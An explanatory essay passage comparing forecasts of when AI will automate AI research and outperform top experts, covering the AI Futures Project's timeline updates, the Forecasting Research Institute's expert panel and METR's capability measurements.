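Forecasters who have followed the same events disagree by more than 20 years. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The group released its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

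The group's original model relied on METR's measurements of the longest programming tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people, as the AI Futures Project explained in August. The model used these to predict when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. The November forecast instead relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is closer to what the group wants to know, but harder for outsiders to check. If nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's progress is right, such estimates may also count gains from reinforcement learning as gains from AI's help with research.

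The forecasts have also moved a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known author, had a middle estimate for human-level AI of 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 he moved his date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings this large show how much their dates depend on the latest few months of it.

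The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. It asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Different wording can't explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project's milestone of beating top experts at virtually everything is even more demanding.

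The panel's dates combine many people's separate judgements, made without a shared model, so they don't rest on one kind of evidence. The question leads forecasters to focus on the occupation where AI will take longest to succeed, because a single profession in which it still falls short would delay the date. The panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and before OpenAI published its loss data. Forecasters of this kind have been much too cautious about AI before, as they were about the IMO gold medal.

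METR's latest tests offer the panel little support on the narrower question of AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Those results, and the fact that so much of the work has a clear score, make automated AI research within a few years plausible. The AI Futures Project extends this forecast to virtually every task by 2028, which is much less secure. Most occupations are more like the shop's returns page than the Bun port, and in the studies of programmers, the gains from AI shrank when the work depended on what people wanted.
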